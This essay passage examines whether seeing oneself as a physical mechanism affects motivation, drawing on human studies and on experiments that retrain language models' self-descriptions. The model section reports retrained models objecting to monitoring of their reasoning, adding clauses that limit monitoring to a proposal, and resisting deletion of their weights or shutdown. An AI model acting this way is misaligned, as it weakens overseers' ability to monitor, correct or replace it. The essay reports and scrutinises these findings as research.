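The correlations with exercise are so strong that they are hard to believe. The free will scale had a reliability of 0.72, where 1 would mean no random error, and participants reported their exercise by answering a single question. If that question had a reliability of 0.7, the highest correlation one could expect to observe, even if belief in free will and exercise went together perfectly, would be

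√(0.72 × 0.7) = 0.71.

The correlation of 0.63 in the first study is nearly nine-tenths of that maximum. Yet belief in free will correlates only about 0.2 with life satisfaction, and self-efficacy, which Bandura's theory links directly to persistence, correlated only 0.28 with exercise in the third study. People who like to present themselves as disciplined may have overstated both their exercise and their belief that everyone controls their own life. St Quinton and Crescioni call for replications that observe health behaviour directly.

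Their fourth study gives another reason to doubt that belief in free will causes people to exercise. In it, 364 people reported whether they intended to be physically active, how they felt about it and how much control they had over it. Attitudes to exercise, such as finding it enjoyable, accounted for about two-thirds of the link between belief in free will and the intention to exercise, and perceived control for about a fifth. Giving up belief in free will could easily lower Ana's sense of control, but it is hard to see why it would make running less enjoyable. It is easier to see how exercise could strengthen the belief, since someone who likes running and goes often regularly sees herself do what she set out to do, and may generalise from that.

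Health campaigns sometimes depict the body as a machine, with food as its fuel. In 2021 Andrea Weihrauch and Szu-Chi Huang reported that such images lead people to think they should choose food as a machine would, by calculation and without feeling. After seeing the images, people who were confident they could control their eating made healthier choices, but people who lacked that confidence made less healthy ones. Being asked to eat like a machine is discouraging for someone who has already failed at several diets. The images did less harm when the researchers added material that made this way of choosing seem achievable.

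Of these experiments, this one may come closest to showing people a picture of themselves as mechanisms and observing what they then do. The picture helped people who already felt able to manage their eating and harmed those who did not, so a campaign that tested its posters only on the first group would miss the harm.

### Whether people think of themselves as brains

A physical explanation can affect people in these ways only if they adopt it. In 2013 Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe reviewed research on whether neuroscience had changed how ordinary people understand themselves. They concluded that people had mostly fitted ideas from neuroscience into what they already thought about themselves and others. A parent who values discipline, for instance, can take a fact about the developing brain as one more reason for it. Some commentators had instead predicted that people would start to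 see themselves as their brains and regard their lives as determined.

The two researchers later interviewed 48 people in London. Many saw brain research as something for scientists and rarely thought about their own brains. The brain came to mind mainly when something went wrong with it. Martyn Pickersgill, Sarah Cunningham-Burley and Paul Martin reached a similar conclusion from group discussions, and in 2011 described the brain as having "mundane significance". People found the brain interesting and sometimes used it to explain a mood or a habit, but they kept their other ways of talking about themselves. This fits Nahmias's suggestion that most people are "theory-lite" about the mind.

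Even patients who take drugs that act on the brain may not think much about what the drugs do. In the interviews on recurrent depression, many people said that their illness came from a chemical imbalance, and some compared antidepressants to insulin for diabetics. But one patient called them "happy pills" and had never given much thought to what they did. If patients like this one took part in a study of how brain-based beliefs affect recovery, the study would measure an opinion they formed while filling in the questionnaire.

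*Self-rated amygdala activity* found more distress among students who thought that their own biology differed from that of their peers. These students may have been distressed first and looked for an explanation afterwards. If illness is what usually draws people's attention to their brains, those who think about themselves in physical terms will be less happy on average, even if thinking this way does them no harm. Believing that one's biology is unusual also differs from physicalism, which holds that everyone's feelings depend on the body.

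## Experiments that change how language models describe themselves

When people come to see themselves as mechanisms, other things in their lives often change too. They may have fallen ill, left a church or taken up meditation, any of which could affect their mood on its own. Researchers can come closer to changing only the self-description with language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting text. They train copies of one model on different answers to questions such as "What are you?" and compare what the copies write about other subjects. These experiments measure answers and choices, so they don't show whether models experience anything.

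### Claiming to be conscious

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, normally denies that it is conscious or has feelings. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, trained it on 600 short examples of an AI answering that it was conscious and had feelings, then tested it on 20 subjects the examples had not covered. The retrained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also favoured more independence and a lasting memory, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and answered that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Its answers on some subjects, such as whether it wanted a physical body, did not clearly change.

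The training also affected some of the model's work. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It did this openly, and it remained helpful on tasks that conflicted with its stated preferences. Two other models changed in the same directions, but less.

It is less clear why these preferences appeared. Chua and colleagues produced even larger shifts by simply instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, so the training may have taught it to play a part. Someone who commented on their post asked the original model how good or bad various things would be for a conscious AI. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the preferences that Chua and colleagues had found. The commenter used only one answer to one prompt, but the result suggests a simple explanation:

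1. GPT-4.1 had already learned from human writing that deleting a conscious AI would be bad.
2. The training taught it to describe itself as a conscious AI.
3. So it answered that deleting it would be bad.

People may react similarly to a new self-description. The idea that she is a machine may discourage Ana from training if she thinks machines are helpless, but encourage her if she thinks people can repair and improve them. Depressed people's reactions to biological explanations seem to depend on similar assumptions.

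### Describing itself as a machine

Training a model to claim consciousness moves it away from a mechanistic self-description. Chua and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4.1 to say it was running on a toaster, and it did not behave significantly differently from the original. A strange new claim about its hardware was therefore not enough to produce the new preferences. But GPT-4.1 already described itself as a machine without feelings, so neither this copy nor another they trained to deny being conscious can show what happens when a system first adopts that description.

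In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained two versions of each of five small models, rewarding one version for human-like answers and penalising the other for them. They wrote 100 questions on subjects such as identity, self-preservation and fear of death, and used 90 for training. Each model gave several answers to a question, and its original version scored how human-like they were. The researchers asked both trained versions of one model whether they were anxious that their existence would end. The human-like version said that it was, while the machine-like version replied that it had no self that could feel anxious.

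Since the training had covered fear of death, these answers mainly show that the training worked. Tests of other abilities are more informative. The two versions did about equally well on most tests of reasoning, planning and following instructions. The human-like versions answered slightly more questions correctly on a test in which users often gave their own opinions, but did slightly worse on a test about common misconceptions.

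This fits the prediction that seeing oneself as a mechanism changes little. However, the tests did not require a model to persist at a difficult task, which is where Holton and Bandura would expect discouragement to show. The researchers also compared the two versions mainly with each other, so a difference between them doesn't show which one had moved away from the original model.

### Identifying with a physical thing

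A language model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, stored in computer files. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models to identify with their weights. The 1,200 training examples explained what "I" referred to, what would turn it into something else and when it would end. They contained no preferences, value judgements or claims about consciousness. Hao and Ho trained other copies to identify with the process currently running, the model's family of past and future versions, its goal or its preferences. They then described an operator who proposed to end one of these things, and asked each model to approve or decline.

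Hao and Ho report that models trained to identify with their weights rejected deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than untrained models. Their results for the five individual models show a smaller increase of 18 points, from 53 to 71 per cent, and the rate fell in one model. The 45-point figure is closer to the gap of about 47 points between these models and copies that had learned other self-descriptions. The table averages the individual results.

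| Proposal | Untrained models rejecting it | Models identifying with their weights rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights and delete the old ones | 53% | 71% |
| End the running process | 29% | 11% |
| End the model family | 39% | 52% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 52% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 74% |
| Average | 57% | 52% |

The figures for untrained models are rough, partly because one of them usually refused to decide. It reached a decision about deleting its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

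Identifying with a physical thing did not make the models indifferent to what happened to them. They protected their weights more and their goals and preferences less, while their average rate of rejection fell only slightly. The shift was much larger when the models ranked what to carry over to a second deployment. Models that identified with their weights put their exact weights first about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained models.

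The researchers also proposed shutting a model down and deleting its weights while another system took over its work. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time if the replacement was an identical copy, but only 18 per cent if it was an unrelated model. For models without this training, the figures were 47 and 58 per cent. The training had taught models that anything with the same weights was "you", so being replaced by an identical copy did not count as ending.

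Models that identified with the running process approved replacement by an identical copy only 11 per cent of the time. A running process is at least as physical as a stored file, but the models had been trained to see it as something that could not continue elsewhere. Their answers therefore depended on what they had learned to count as survival, which the idea of being physical did not determine.

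Physicalism leaves the same question open for people. Two physicalists can agree that Ana is wholly physical but disagree about whether an exact duplicate of her would be Ana. If one thinks Ana is a particular living body, he will regard the destruction of that body as her death, even if the duplicate lives. Someone closer to Parfit may think the duplicate would preserve most of what matters in survival. A survey that measured only belief in physicalism would group them together, although they might feel very differently about death.

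Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and all their tests were choices in imaginary situations. The training examples also specified when the models would "end". People usually write about their own end as something to avoid, so a model that has learned to describe an event as its end may simply imitate that writing and treat the event as something to avoid.

### Hope and control

Instead of retraining models, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, altered their internal activity. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for answers that affirmed consciousness (μ₁) and for answers that denied it (μ₀). The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of one, gives a direction:

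*v* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

They then added a multiple of *v* to the internal activity of three small, older models while the models answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The models' answers about hope, feelings and freedom moved closer to those of the people in the survey. On a question about how much control respondents had over how their lives turned out, the models' average rose from 0.10 to 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 for people.

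This result may not support the prediction of despair. Models that denied having minds gave answers that suggested little control over their lives, and people who feel less in control tend to be less satisfied with their lives. But the models may have been avoiding the question. The instructions told them that they could choose a neutral option if they had reservations about answering, and their original average of 0.10 was close to neutral.

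Nor does becoming more human-like mean becoming happier. Kim and colleagues measured the gap between people's answers and a model's by adding up the following quantity for every possible answer, where *p* is the share of people who give it and *q* is the probability that the model gives it:

*p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The total is zero if the two sets of answers match. Suppose 60 per cent of people call themselves happy, and a model does so 95 per cent of the time. The total is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) ≈ 0.56. If the model starts calling itself happy only 60 per cent of the time, the total falls to zero, so a model can become more human-like by reporting less happiness. Reported happiness and hope did rise in this experiment, but the measure of closeness could not have shown that.

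The intervention affected much more than the models' descriptions of themselves. The next table gives average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much various things have minds, feelings or intentions.

| Thing rated | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | Not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
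| Nature, such as mountains and the wind | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | Not asked |

Before the intervention, the models' ratings of technology almost matched people's. Afterwards, they rated nearly everything about 7 and hardly distinguished humans from televisions. They also became more likely to say that vampires and werewolves exist. The direction may partly represent a tendency to agree, or to describe anything in human terms, and either could raise the scores for hope and control. The models also scored 6.8 percentage points lower on one of two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that claiming consciousness caused the other changes.

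### From trained text to people

Because language models learn from human writing, their answers may reveal what people associate with being a machine or having a mind. These answers are much weaker evidence of how adopting either description would affect a person. For example, GPT-4.1 could write sadly about being shut down because it had learned from stories about sad robots, but a person could read the same stories without becoming sad about being a physical system.

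A model's answers about itself are often a poor guide even to its own behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared questionnaire answers with 2,500 samples of the models' writing, which 151 people helped to rate, and found an average correlation of only 0.09. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap when the questions closely matched the situations used to test behaviour.

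Models' self-descriptions do sometimes match their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers to specific questions can predict its behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, if the questions and the task come in the same session. When they came in separate sessions, the answers still predicted some behaviour, but no longer predicted how far the models would flatter users or agree with them. A retrained model that objects in a questionnaire to being shut down might therefore behave no differently elsewhere.

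Models can also miss changes of meaning that people notice. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and models to rate actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, rated them at −3.90 and −3.82. Newer models may well handle this example better, but one correct answer would not show that they react to a new self-description as people do.

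*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. The training that turns a model into a useful assistant made it slightly worse at predicting what people did. The experiments on self-description all used models that had already had such training. Giving a model details about a participant, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. Telling a model to answer as a physicalist is therefore unlikely to show how a particular physicalist would behave.

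People also have evidence about themselves that these models did not get from their training examples. Ana can check a discouraging description of herself against her running times, and according to Metzinger's theory, her sense of self draws on signals from her body. The 600 examples changed GPT-4.1's answers but gave it no comparable experience of trying something and succeeding.

The model experiments are more useful for suggesting what to ask people. Researchers could ask physicalists whether an exact duplicate would be them, what they associate with machines and how much control they expect to have, then follow their mood and persistence over several months. If their answers predicted discouragement better than physicalism itself did, this would support the idea that people react mainly to what they think being physical implies.
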